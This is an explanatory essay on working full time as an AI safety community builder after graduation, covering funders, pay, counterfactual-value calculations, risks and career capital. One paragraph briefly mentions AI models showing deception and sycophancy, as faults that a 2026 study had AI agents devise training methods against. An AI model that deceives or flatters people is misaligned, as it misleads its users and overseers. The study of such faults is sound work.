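# Full-time AI safety community building after graduation as a career choice

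## The job and who pays for it

Community building is the work of recruiting, teaching and connecting people through local groups, events and one-to-one conversations. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, it happens mostly at universities, where students meet to learn about the subject and help one another enter the field. Student volunteers do most of the work in their spare time. A few graduates are paid to do it full time, and "organizer" here mostly means them. They have chosen it over object-level work, which is work on the problem itself, such as safety research, policy or engineering. Community building is part of fieldbuilding, the wider work of developing talent and infrastructure for AI safety, which also includes research training programmes and workshops.

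Someone considering the job has to ask what the recruits will go on to do and how a year or two of organizing will affect the organizer's own career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials, reputation and savings that improve a person's later options. Both depend on what the job involves and how long funders will pay for it, which have both changed since 2018.

### What an organizer does in a term

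University groups usually start the term with an introductory course, often called a fellowship although it is unpaid. A typical one, run by EA Cambridge, lasts six weeks and takes about two and a half hours a week, for readings, a 90-minute discussion and a project. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many of the people and much of the money behind AI safety groups came from that movement. AI safety groups use the same course format with different readings. The organizer chooses the syllabus, advertises the course, sorts the applications and finds students able to lead the discussions.

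Most people who take the course go no further. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups, set each of ten groups at top universities yearly targets of 50 students finishing the introductory course, 15 to 20 attending an EA conference, and eight or more taking significant action on what they had learned. So after the first six weeks, a good organizer focuses on a few people, with one-to-one conversations about degrees and careers, reading groups for those who want more, a weekend retreat, and help with applications. CEA thinks this period often determines whether a student stays involved.

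Bergal and Zabel, who announced the foundation Open Philanthropy's new round of funding for organizers in 2022, described the work as intellectually and emotionally demanding. Organizers must know several hard topics well enough to lead discussions among very bright people close to their own age. They also mentor and manage their peers, run large events and resolve conflicts, usually without a manager of their own. Bergal valued truth-seeking and understanding of the subject more than ambition, because an energetic organizer who misunderstands the ideas will misrepresent them to more people. Bergal also preferred having a small core of members who discuss the problems in depth to constantly trying to recruit more people.

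The best practical argument for paying a graduate rather than a student is that a graduate can keep the group going through several changes of student committee, though only if the funding lasts that long. Stanford's EA group had several members in 2015 who later became prominent in the movement. After they graduated, according to CEA, the group had one active member for a few years from 2016 and got nobody new deeply involved.

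Members of city and national groups mostly have jobs already and do not leave every June, so organizers do less teaching from scratch and spend more time giving advice and making introductions. Naomi N (2026), in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, credited the city and national groups that CEA funds with helping people navigate policy hubs, supporting hundreds of members in their next steps and incubating new organisations. CEA tried to write a standard playbook for such groups but could not, partly because the best ones run quite different programmes and partly because the groups depend so much on who leads them. City organizers therefore have to work out more for themselves than campus organizers do.

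Groups devoted to AI safety alone are fairly new. There were few in 2022, when Bergal and Zabel were writing, and a student worried about AI would usually have ended up in an EA group. They wanted to fund AI safety groups because, as Zabel argued, people don't need sophisticated philosophy to think human extinction is bad. Someone who hears a convincing case that AI might cause it can start on the problem directly, and may have no interest in the cost-effectiveness of charities, for which EA was best known. Zabel also expected less awkwardness over money, because a well-paid organizer looks stranger in a club about the best use of money than in one that people associate with the technology industry.

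Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring talent into AI safety, at first supported about 50 university groups. By late 2025 it counted nearly 100 and had given them more than $1.4 million in grants.

### Who has paid, and on what terms

CEA began its Community Building Grants in 2018 to fund campus, city and national groups. When it replaced the campus part in 2021, it published a list of what had gone wrong. CEA had made grants for only a year at a time, so organizers could not plan beyond that. Some feared they would lose both their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of standards they could not see. Grantees were not CEA staff, got little continuing support, and had no clear next step when the money ended. Some had only part-time funding and took other jobs to get by. The role was also hard to explain to people outside EA.

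Under the replacement, the Campus Specialist programme, CEA offered at least two years' employment at one of its chosen universities, with health insurance, a £2,000 development budget and 30% of working time free for other projects. A graduate with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, depending on location, or £42,200 to £46,300 in the United Kingdom. Anyone CEA dismissed early for poor performance would get six months' salary. Specialists did not need to have attended the university where they worked. CEA planned to have at least a dozen "Campus Centres" by 2024, each with an office and several full-time staff. It justified the expense with an estimate that its best specialists could create tens of millions of dollars of value a year.

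CEA closed the programme in 2022, before anyone hired under it could have served the two years. The head of its groups team said the main reason was lack of focus, because the team had been trying to serve new student groups, established groups at top universities and city groups all at once. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average and help from others at 5.1, though CEA noted that its score may have been lower because the survey divided its services more finely. Organizers had asked for management and job stability, but the management CEA provided, through weekly remote calls, was less useful than it had hoped. CEA also worried that it was discouraging others from trying things by seeming to own the whole area. It said its view of the value of the work had not changed, which may well be true, but that did little to protect anyone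 who had planned around the job.

Open Philanthropy took over with two schemes. The University Organizer Fellowship paid students and non-students to run groups at any university, part time or full time. Open Philanthropy at first offered full-time organizers who were not undergraduates $60,000 to $95,000 a year in the United States, plus $14,050 for health insurance. It later offered $5,500 to $7,000 a month, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year, plus a $10,000 health stipend and up to a quarter more pay for work that needed technical expertise. The British rate was £4,000 to £5,000 a month. Fellows could spend 10% of their time developing skills, a third of what CEA had allowed. Open Philanthropy also returned to the arrangement CEA had been trying to leave behind, paying fellows by grant, usually in a lump sum, rather than as employees or contractors.

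The second scheme, the Century Fellowship, offered more than $100,000 a year for two years to a few particularly promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy intended it partly for outstanding full-time organizers. Zabel wanted to make community building "a highly compelling career path".

Most of the University Organizer grants went to fellows working 15 hours a week or less. Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for fellows in more than a hundred places. That is less than $60,000 per place over the whole period, which is under one year's pay for a full-time organizer.

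In late 2024 Open Philanthropy split the programme. EA groups went back to CEA. AI safety groups stayed, but Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates to run them. It still funded group expenses, stipends for graduate students, and people who worked full time on programmes for university students. Open Philanthropy found the decision hard, but paying undergraduates to run a society is unusual on most campuses, and it did not want organizers who already had unconventional ideas to explain to have to defend their stipends too. Critics on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, replied that a club about cost-effectiveness should not give up a cost-effective expense because it looks odd. Others feared that only students with family money would now be able to organize. One organizer running a group alone said a part-time grant had mattered most in getting it started. The change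 also affects full-time organizers, because the undergraduates on their teams are now much more likely to be volunteers with paid jobs elsewhere.

Full-time campus jobs had become rare on the EA side. CEA (2024) reported that it had taken over the funding of full-time university organizers, "currently just two". It had no application portal for new organizers and asked anyone interested to send an email.

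The following year, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its university group programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, saying that organizers needed more active support than a foundation could give. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship provides mentoring and money for the group. If a group has no legal entity, another nonprofit, BERI, holds the funds as fiscal sponsor, and the organizer spends them using a card with a spending limit. Kairos said that the logistics of stipends for graduate students were not yet settled, and it did not say what would happen to full-time organizers who were not students.

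### What a graduate can be hired to do now

The money has grown very quickly since then. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and said it was hiring for ten roles. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it made the announcement, and it aimed for 18 by the end of the year. Part of the grant is for a new Groups team. Until now Pathfinder has funded groups and paired their leaders with other organizers as mentors. Kairos also wants to start groups at more top universities, set up residencies where organizers can learn from and help other groups, and fund regional organizers who each serve a larger number of groups.

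The regional organizer is the closest role in these plans to the old full-time post, but it is still only planned, with no published salary or list of regions. The staff jobs are more definite, because employers advertised them during 2026. The main places to find such openings are Kairos's own postings and the *Opportunities Board*, a job listing that CEA runs. In early 2026 CEA also advertised for a *Program Manager, Global Groups* to manage its worldwide support for groups, and described scalable support for volunteer organizers as the key to growth. Several of the 2026 deadlines have passed, so the postings are more useful as a guide to pay than as a list of openings.

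| Post | Annual pay | Whom the holder serves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (Groups), Kairos, remote | $105,000–145,000; up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area | AI safety organizers worldwide | Kairos |
| Head of Groups, Kairos, remote | $140,000–195,000; up to $270,000 in the Bay Area | The whole network of groups, including decisions on their funding | Kairos |
| Generalist (Operations), Kairos, remote | $90,000–160,000 | More than 100 fiscally sponsored groups, and Kairos itself | *Opportunities Board* |
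| On-site Community Builder, NEST, five US cities | $90,000–110,000 | University EA groups, in person | *Opportunities Board* |
| Operations Associate or Manager, Cambridge, UK | £40,000–65,000 | One AI safety fieldbuilding hub | *Opportunities Board* |
| Program Manager, Global Groups, CEA, remote | about £72,000 | Volunteer EA organizers worldwide | CEA |

A "generalist" works in operations, management, programmes or founding rather than specializing in research. At Kairos, the generalist on the Groups team runs mentoring, grants and onboarding for Pathfinder, plans events for organizers, and helps the best organizers move into full-time AI safety work. The job at NEST (the Network for EA Support & Training) is closer to traditional organizing. Its community builders work on site in Boston, New York, Chicago, Los Angeles or Washington, where they mentor student organizers, advise members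 one to one, and take over logistics so that the students can think about strategy. NEST serves EA groups, so it may be a poor fit for someone who wants to work only on AI safety.

No public source shows whether anyone still pays a non-student to run a single campus AI safety group full time. Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that it would go on funding full-time work for students, then closed the programme, and neither it nor Kairos has said whether such posts still exist. For EA groups, the one sign that they do is CEA's advertisement in late 2026 for a "University Organizer Fellow: EA Cambridge". That post is at a single university, but its title doesn't show whether it is full time or open to graduates. A graduate with a particular campus in mind would do better to ask Kairos or CEA directly than to count on a standing programme.

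Paid city jobs are easier to find but hard to get. CEA's Community Building Grants still support ten city and national EA groups, including those in New York, Washington, Germany and the Netherlands, and one AI safety group, AI Safety India. The program is closed to new groups, so a newcomer needs a vacancy at a group that already has a grant. CEA's spending on the program fell by 22% in 2025, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). During 2026 CEA has been moving the grants to EA Funds, its grantmaking arm, and has wound down the regular check-ins and other help that came with them. Naomi N conceded that this might make good organizers harder to recruit and keep. Other city groups can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funded EA Barcelona's community building from 2023 to 2025. The group then switched from a paid model to volunteers, and its *The reality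 of long term EA community building* cites professional risk as one reason.

On campuses, the paid job has largely moved from running one group to supporting many. This is a modest change, because full-time posts at a single university were never common and CEA's attempt to make them so lasted about a year. But there are now more jobs supporting many groups, and they pay better. Pathfinder grew from 15 organizers a semester to over 100 while Kairos had a very small staff, and no scheme that put a salaried graduate on each campus could have grown that fast. At CEA's ten pilot universities, where CEA mentors the student organizers, the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 in 2024 to 84 in 2025, by Li and colleagues' count. Nobody has compared those groups with similar ones that had a full-time organizer, so the figures show that mentored students can build a group, but not whether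 a resident graduate would have built a better one.

In the newer job, the graduate trains the students, distributes the money and runs the events where organizers meet, while the students now teach the introductory course and have most of the conversations with newcomers. The job pays a good deal more than the campus posts did, but it is not obviously more secure. Kairos has two years of funding from one foundation, which also funds CEA's city grants, and one of the first commenters on Kairos's announcement advised it to be ready to fire some people after growing so fast.

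## How much an organizer adds compared with object-level work

The usual case for organizing is that bringing several able people into a field can achieve more than working in it oneself, which is known as the multiplier argument. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) compares spending a little time on object-level work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of the friend's career. In this example, recruiting the friend almost doubles what the first person achieves in a lifetime.

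Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said the argument for organizing depends on how good the organizer's forgone object-level work would have been and how easily the organizer can persuade people of similar ability to do such work. It also depends on whether those people would have done it anyway and whether they start in time to be useful.

A new graduate usually gives up a first job or a research traineeship, which is a smaller loss to the field than an experienced researcher's work. Bergal's boldest claim is that many of the marginal hires at organizations such as Apollo Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, who are further into their careers, could found or join a young fieldbuilding organization and would do more good there. This supports starting an organization like Kairos, but applies only partly to running a group on one campus. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research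 organization Redwood, told Bergal that people able to found or join such an organization should strongly consider it, but he did not know how many there were.

An older memo by Shlegeris, which CEA quoted when it launched the Campus Specialist programme, is closer to the graduate's case. Shlegeris considered students who don't hate organizing and attend a suitable university whose group has less than two full-time people's worth of work behind it. He thought there was an 80% chance that the best use of such a student's degree would include at least one full-time year of organizing. The limit of two matters because a third organizer on the same campus probably adds much less than the first.

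Bergal said she had no "rigorous method" for comparing fieldbuilding with object-level work and thought a variety of cases were plausible. She relied on her own intuition and that of colleagues and people in the field. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for AI-related fieldbuilding, so it has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, but it also has a reason to think well of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people underrate fieldbuilding but wanted those doing object-level work to spend more of their time on it, an option the story of the friend leaves out.

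The hardest premise to check is the counterfactual share, the part of a recruit's contribution that would not have happened without the organizer. The recruit might have found the field a year later through a book or a podcast. If the recruit takes a job that another applicant would have done nearly as well, the field gains only the difference between the two. Even without a paid graduate, students would probably have run some kind of group.

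### A worked example

CEA quantified the argument in a footnote, estimating that one year's recruits at a campus would create about $80 million of additional value. It assumed that the campus produces ten highly engaged alumni a year and that each creates an additional $2 million of value a year for 40 years, and it discounted future value by roughly 20% a year. It said the true figure was lower "because of counterfactuals", which it expected, elsewhere in the same post, to reduce the total several-fold.

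At a 20% discount rate, $2 million a year for 40 years is worth 2 × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2, almost exactly $10 million today, so ten recruits are worth $100 million. If they start work a year later, the figure falls to $83 million, close to CEA's estimate. The first ten years account for 84% of the value, so assuming 40 years rather than a shorter period makes little difference.

| Counterfactual share | Same as bringing each career forward by | Recruits start at once | Recruits start a year later |
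|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | $100 million | $83 million |
| 50% | 3.8 years | $50 million | $42 million |
| 10% | 7 months | $10 million | $8.3 million |
| 2% | 6 weeks | $2 million | $1.7 million |

The speed-up column helps interpret the percentages. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had perhaps led her to take it seriously six months sooner. At CEA's discount rate, six months is worth about 9% of a career's value. An organizer can therefore reach a share near 10% by helping people who would have entered the field anyway to do so about six months sooner.

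If the organizer could have produced $2 million of value in the same year by doing object-level work, organizing is about 25 times as valuable at a counterfactual share of 50%, five times as valuable at 10%, and roughly equal at 2%. Nobody knows how to measure the value of a year's object-level work, but the $2 million cancels out of the comparison as long as the organizer is about as able as the recruits. The counterfactual share, the only input for which CEA gave no number, can change the answer 25-fold, while a year's delay changes it by a sixth.

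The number of recruits also matters, and ten is a generous estimate. CEA said that top campuses were then producing eight to ten highly engaged people a year before any counterfactual adjustment, and it expected a specialist to "contribute to" that total alongside others. More recently, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, reported more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles and called it an outlier year. An organizer who can claim two recruits a year needs a share of 10% to break even.

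*AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contains a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven staff. The result would be 71 careers per staff member at 50% and about three at 2%.

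80,000 Hours again assumed the 10%, choosing a figure that would look modest. The seven is also uncertain. According to a footnote, the sum leaves out volunteers and others who lead course discussions, alumni who will later leave the field, and alumni who have yet to enter it. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now lists a team of 20. Dividing by 20 gives five careers each at a share of 10% and one each at 2%. This understates the number per person, since some of the 20 run grants and other programmes and many alumni took their course when the team was smaller. However, the staff have had up to five years to produce these careers. Even so, BlueDot looks effective on most assumptions, because a few people can put thousands through an online course.

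CEA's target for the introductory course is 50 students a year. If one in seven of them entered the field, as with BlueDot, that would be seven people. On CEA's figures, 10% of the credit for seven careers is worth about $7 million, which is more than the $2 million the organizer forgoes by not taking the research job. With 2% of the credit, the organizer's contribution is worth $1.4 million, and the research job would have been the better choice. One in seven may also be too high for first-year students with only a casual interest in the subject.

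### What the surveys and placement counts can support

The most quoted figure for university groups comes from a 2023 survey. Coefficient Giving asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, more than named anything else. By comparison, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named EA conferences and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early about AI risk.

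Bergal acknowledged that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations it was trying to assess, and that people may have thought of projects Coefficient Giving funds because Coefficient Giving was asking. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people reached AI safety through EA than do now. Even with better sampling, the survey couldn't show how many group members went on to do something unrelated, or how many of the 82 would have arrived by another route, because it only covered people who were in the field or on their way into it. The worked example therefore shouldn't use the 25% as a counterfactual share.

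An earlier survey, from 2020, has more detail on groups. Rose, who ran it at Open Philanthropy, chose people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently. That gives a funder current information, but it makes recent programmes look more important than they would in the field as a whole. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, and Open Philanthropy scored each by how much respondents said it had helped them. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points, or 53% when Open Philanthropy gave some respondents more weight. Some of that lead comes from their age, since several other top universities had no group until 2016 or later.

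A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that organizing was how the group had influenced them. If some students become committed professionals because they run a group, a graduate who takes over that work may remove part of the benefit. Neither survey separates groups with a paid full-time organizer from those that students ran in their spare time, which were the majority. The results are therefore only weak evidence that paying a graduate to run a group improves it, though they are decent evidence that groups matter.

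The individual accounts that Bergal collected have the same limitation. She chose them by hand, though they are persuasive within their narrow scope. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, thought the Harvard AI Safety Team was "probably fairly counterfactual" and credited the job to a conversation with Shlegeris at one of the team's retreats. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, said members of the same group kept pushing people to apply to programmes and made sure a promising newcomer stayed involved. In Wu's account, at least, those members were students.

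Stanford's EA group, which became inactive in 2016, is the closest thing to a test of what happens without an organizer. CEA concluded that the movement had probably lost a few people of the calibre of its earlier members. But nobody traced the students who would have joined in those years, and CEA granted that they are probably doing exciting and useful things. The episode also doesn't show that a group needs a salaried graduate to keep going. A few years later, full-time Stanford students started MATS as a part-time project, and it is now one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers.

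In the most recent count, Kairos found that about 80 people from its programmes now work full time in AI safety at organizations it considers core to the field. It had an AI agent search for participants from all its programmes, then checked each result by hand. Kairos called the count conservative and believed its own work was the main cause in a large fraction of cases, because it reaches people early, many had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after.

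These are reasonable grounds for thinking the effect is above zero. They are weaker evidence of its size, since someone who came through Kairos alone might have come through another programme had Kairos not existed. The 80 include not only Pathfinder's organizers but also people from SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors, and from a series of workshops. Ordinary members of the groups Kairos supports would not be counted unless they had also joined a Kairos programme. Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence of the counterfactual share than any number of success stories.

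### Arriving too late

AI may soon do the work that organizers recruit people to do. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* argues that once AI can do 99% of remote jobs, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete, so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems. The commenter would already put less effort into beginners.

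The worry has become more concrete since then. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could devise training methods against ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The study covered only faults that public benchmarks already measure, which excludes much of safety research, but beginners would normally start on well-defined problems like these.

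Part of the reply is that people now start contributing sooner. When Kairos started, it estimated that its best participants took one to three years to go from first engaging with the field to first doing useful work in it. It now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to switch. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds to start new student groups, likewise says it is not uncommon for top students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months.

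If time is short, a few months' delay before recruits start work can change whether organizing is the better choice. Assume that human work stays useful for only three more years, the counterfactual share is 10%, and CEA's other figures are unchanged. Ten recruits who start after one year then add about $2.5 million, slightly more than the organizer gave up. If they start after two years, they add $1.2 million, which is less than the organizer gave up.

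Kairos's estimate covers only the people it considers most promising, roughly the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Someone who drops out of university to work on AI risk might well have done so without a student group. The organizer may therefore deserve the least credit for the recruits who arrive in time.

The other part of the reply is that AI safety needs more than researchers. Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation argued in April 2026 that generalists are now the scarcest people. They thought it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work, and that motivated juniors can learn generalist jobs quickly enough to help even if less than three years remain. This seems right to me, but it only supports the case for organizers who send people into such jobs.

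 Most Pathfinder participants have so far gone into research, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Feeding the AI companies

Some recruits will end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. Commenters on Bergal's post raised this concern about fieldbuilding in general, and one defence used invented round numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 people to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This defence works only if the ratio is what matters. The extra 500 people working on capabilities are still a problem for anyone who cares mainly about how fast capabilities advance.

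In MATS's alumni analysis, 49% were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on capabilities. A commenter from MATS gave a lower ratio from its longer-term career data, of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much damage as a safety researcher does good. The commenter thought it would take about 100 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out one safety researcher, but that ten would not be a crazy estimate. No student group has published comparable figures, and counting jobs doesn't account for the possibility that some safety research speeds up capabilities.

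The historical version of the objection is harder to answer. One commenter loosely traced the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier efforts to build a community around existential risk, and thought that counting these companies would probably make fieldbuilding's overall record strongly negative. One argument in reply was that anyone who blames fieldbuilding for the companies must also credit it with the movement of people worried about them. The other was that, with so much money now in AI, a few more recruits will speed up its development much less than the early ones did. Both sides are guessing what would have happened without that community. An organizer has more control over where the next recruits go, and can steer them away from jobs that seem harmful.

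### Casting too wide a net

Campus outreach is broad, so it may suit AI safety poorly if the field mainly needs a few rare specialists. A group can spend a year running socials and introductory discussions for people who will hardly ever get a job in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and think each additional researcher now adds less, especially outside the top 10%. Many people are also already interested in the field. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos says many applicants were drawn in by recent AI news. Students who learn about AI risk from the news have less need for an organizer to tell them about it.

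This problem is less serious for jobs with few qualified applicants. According to Kairos and Constellation, research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may get hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the core requirements. A recruit who can fill one of those other jobs displaces almost nobody, so a larger share of their work would not have happened otherwise. Student groups also give future generalists somewhere to practise.

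A broad introductory course can still turn up a few exceptional people if the organizer looks for them deliberately, as Khire and colleagues advise. An organizer probably makes more difference at a university without a group than at Harvard, though the 2020 survey suggests that fewer of the recruits will become prominent. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and about 200,000 students attend top-30 universities that have none. The initiative is looking for students to found the missing groups and is considering sending experienced organizers to do some of the early work. A graduate who helps several groups start this way may add more than one who settles at a single university.

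## What organizing does for a later career

Few full-time organizers stay long. In 2022 the head of EA Sweden, whose own job was funded by CEA, studied CEA's community building grantees, mostly in city and national groups, and found that more than 90% left within three years. Many of the ten former organizers who gave exit interviews had seen the job as temporary from the start, a way to learn about the field and explore other careers. A graduate who takes such a job will probably be applying for another one soon, and needs to know whether employers will value those years as much as a first job in research, policy or engineering.

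### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' *Organise an effective altruism local group* was written when there were just over 20 paid full-time organizers. It suggested that students volunteer with a group and then perhaps run one full time for one to three years after graduating, as a stepping stone to other community-building jobs. The experience could be good career capital for someone who wanted to stay within EA, but it might help less with other careers than the alternatives would, because the job is hard to use as a credential. 80,000 Hours rated the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit, and noted that most organizers it knew did not plan to make it a long-term career.

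80,000 Hours was much keener in its April 2026 review of AI safety fieldbuilding, which it ranked among the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, even for people who would do well in research or policy. But it also warned that fieldbuilding offers relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. Fieldbuilders learn a little about many subjects, have less published work to show, and get less training from experienced colleagues. There is no standard way in, and few programmes train people for the work. Moving from object-level work into fieldbuilding is also easier than moving back.

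The older 80,000 Hours review was about EA groups, while the new one covers fieldbuilding of every kind, including grantmaking, managing researchers and making podcasts, with university groups as one of seven examples. The higher rating therefore does not mean that 80,000 Hours now thinks better of running a campus group. The warning about moving back probably applies more strongly to a campus organizer than to someone who manages researchers, since the manager at least works on research every day.

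80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is a fieldbuilding organization. Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, commented on drafts of the new review. So did Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's EA group before joining 80,000 Hours. All this is a reason to discount the review's praise somewhat, but not its warnings, which make it harder for 80,000 Hours and its allies to recruit.

### Skills and training

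An organizer at EA Oxford made the fullest case for organizing as an early career move. One or two people usually do everything in a group, so an organizer practises operations, management, marketing and public speaking at once, while most entry-level jobs are narrower. Organizers can also choose work that teaches them what they want to learn, such as starting a reading group on a subject they want to understand. This organizer understood the basic ideas better after leading the introductory course several times. However, the organizer had been in the job for only a few months and worried that the argument was a justification after the fact. The organizer also said that organizing was the wrong choice for most people.

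One commenter replied that most people would learn more, and faster, in a specialized job at an established organization with good mentors. The commenter had learned far less from running a talent-search organization than from a previous job as a researcher, and perhaps about as much as from an earlier job as a schoolteacher. The commenter had never run a university group and was partly guessing about what support organizers get.

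Organizers' accounts suggest that the guess was a good one. In the 2022 study, former and current organizers ranked the lack of guidance from someone experienced as the worst thing about the job. They also complained of having no colleagues to share the work with and no way of knowing whether they were doing it well. An organizer who had worked full time in Berlin and across Germany for a year and a half had learned a lot, but thought they would have learned much faster with a co-founder, more training or more mentoring. An organizer in Barcelona asked their group's funder what would make the group's work stronger and got an answer too vague to use.

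Support for city organizers has since shrunk. Naomi N expected that organizers would have fewer chances to learn from one another without CEA's retreats for grantees. Campus organizers can get mentors through Kairos, but those mentors are also organizers, so they can help more with running a group than with managing a budget or staff.

The lack of supervision matters because operations and management are harder to learn than they look. *Young EAs should choose projects more carefully* criticized young people for filling gaps in operations "at the cost of building harder-to-acquire skills". A commenter objected that operations is itself really hard, and wished more young people would learn it outside EA, with plenty of mentoring and feedback. On either view, running a group alone is not the best way for a graduate to learn.

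80,000 Hours pointed out that fieldbuilders without a manager can still get some feedback by surveying the people a project reaches, and can use the results to improve the next version. It also expected AI progress to make their social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable, because these are hard to automate. If AI takes over research sooner than other work, that is an advantage over training for junior research jobs. But someone who still wants a technical job will need evidence of technical skill, and the EA Oxford organizer conceded that organizing is a poor way to get it.

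### Contacts and credentials

Organizing is much better for making contacts. One person who worked as an organizer in New York from 2022 to 2024 was turned down for an EA conference in London just before starting the job and accepted for one in San Francisco just after. The organizer was then invited to apply for jobs and to speak at events. Most of the applications failed, but the organizer found applying surprisingly helpful.

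Such contacts matter because much of the hiring for generalist jobs in AI safety depends on personal connections. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* (2026) drew on eight interviews with people who run organizations in the field, mostly in fieldbuilding and governance. Most hired mainly through people they already knew, recommendations from departing staff, or someone they had met at a conference. Open hiring rounds often brought few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. Written applications have also become less informative now that anyone can produce a good one with AI. An organizer who has spent two years meeting employers therefore has a large advantage over an equally able applicant whom those employers don't know.

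An EA organizer's contacts are less useful in AI safety than one might expect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), written by someone who moved from EA organizing into AI safety, calls the road "long and bumpy". According to the paper, even junior fieldbuilders need to know the organizations, the people and the strategic arguments, which change every week. The author made the move through the Astra Fellowship, which provided a mentor and six months of full-time professional development in the San Francisco Bay Area. The author could not imagine an outsider succeeding without something similar. Someone who has run an AI safety group would start with more of this knowledge.

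Employers who know what organizing involves give some weight to it as a credential. According to CEA, Joan Gass, who worked there at the time, said that people hiring for EA organizations constantly asked her to recommend group leaders. A member of CEA's groups staff was especially impressed by candidates who had handed their group over successfully. But according to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline*, employers in AI safety treat experience in EA programmes as a sign of shared values and basic knowledge less consistently than they used to, as the field develops its own identity, and no other credential has replaced it.

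Elsewhere the credential is weak. In the 2022 exit interviews, everyone interested in a career outside EA said the job lacked prestige and career capital they could prove. One commenter was reluctant to become an organizer because they thought most employers would see it as neutral or negative on a CV. EA's reputation can make this worse. Within a few months of the New York organizer starting the job, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by a major EA donor, collapsed, and news broke of sexual harassment in EA. People at events sometimes joked that the organizer was helping to run a cult. An AI safety group without "EA" in its name probably offers some protection from this.

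Others thought the problem was mostly presentation. The head of EA Sweden uses the title of executive director, which sounds good on a CV, and grantees can often choose their own titles. The Berlin organizer thought any employer should see some value in experience building a community of 200 engaged members, but had no data. According to another EA Forum post, companies have career ladders for this kind of work. Salesforce employs people to run groups for its users, with positions up to senior director, and technology companies pay "evangelists" to explain their products to outside developers.

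Commenters were sceptical about the second kind of job. A software engineer who organized EA events casually had the impression that companies want evangelists to be excellent engineers and care less about their organizing. Another noted that Vint Cerf, one of the post's examples, had helped create the internet's basic protocols before becoming an evangelist for Google. Organizing may help someone who already has a technical reputation, but a graduate who organizes full time is putting off the work that would earn one. Jobs managing user communities or events are more realistic, although nobody in the discussion named an EA organizer who had moved into one.

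### Savings and strain

The EA Oxford organizer thought the pay compared well with other competitive graduate jobs and could leave enough savings to fund a period of exploring what to do next. But grants are less secure than a salary. The New York organizer had to buy health insurance privately, and after FTX collapsed, postponed planned donations in case the funding stopped. Other city organizers said short grants made it hard to get a mortgage. Under CEA's 2022 formula, pay rose by only 3% for each year of service. Graduates who could have taken a technical job give up the most money by organizing, since those jobs generally pay more.

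It is unclear how many organizers burn out. The EA Oxford organizer said attrition and burnout were fairly common and knew a few people who had burned out or left early, but blamed poor support rather than the work itself. None of the ten people in the 2022 exit interviews said they had left because of a bad experience. Most said they had found something that suited them better and would let them do more good. One commenter thought this account was too positive and suspected that the interviewees were not being honest. The interviewees may well have been polite, since they were talking to a fellow grantee about a programme that CEA wanted to improve.

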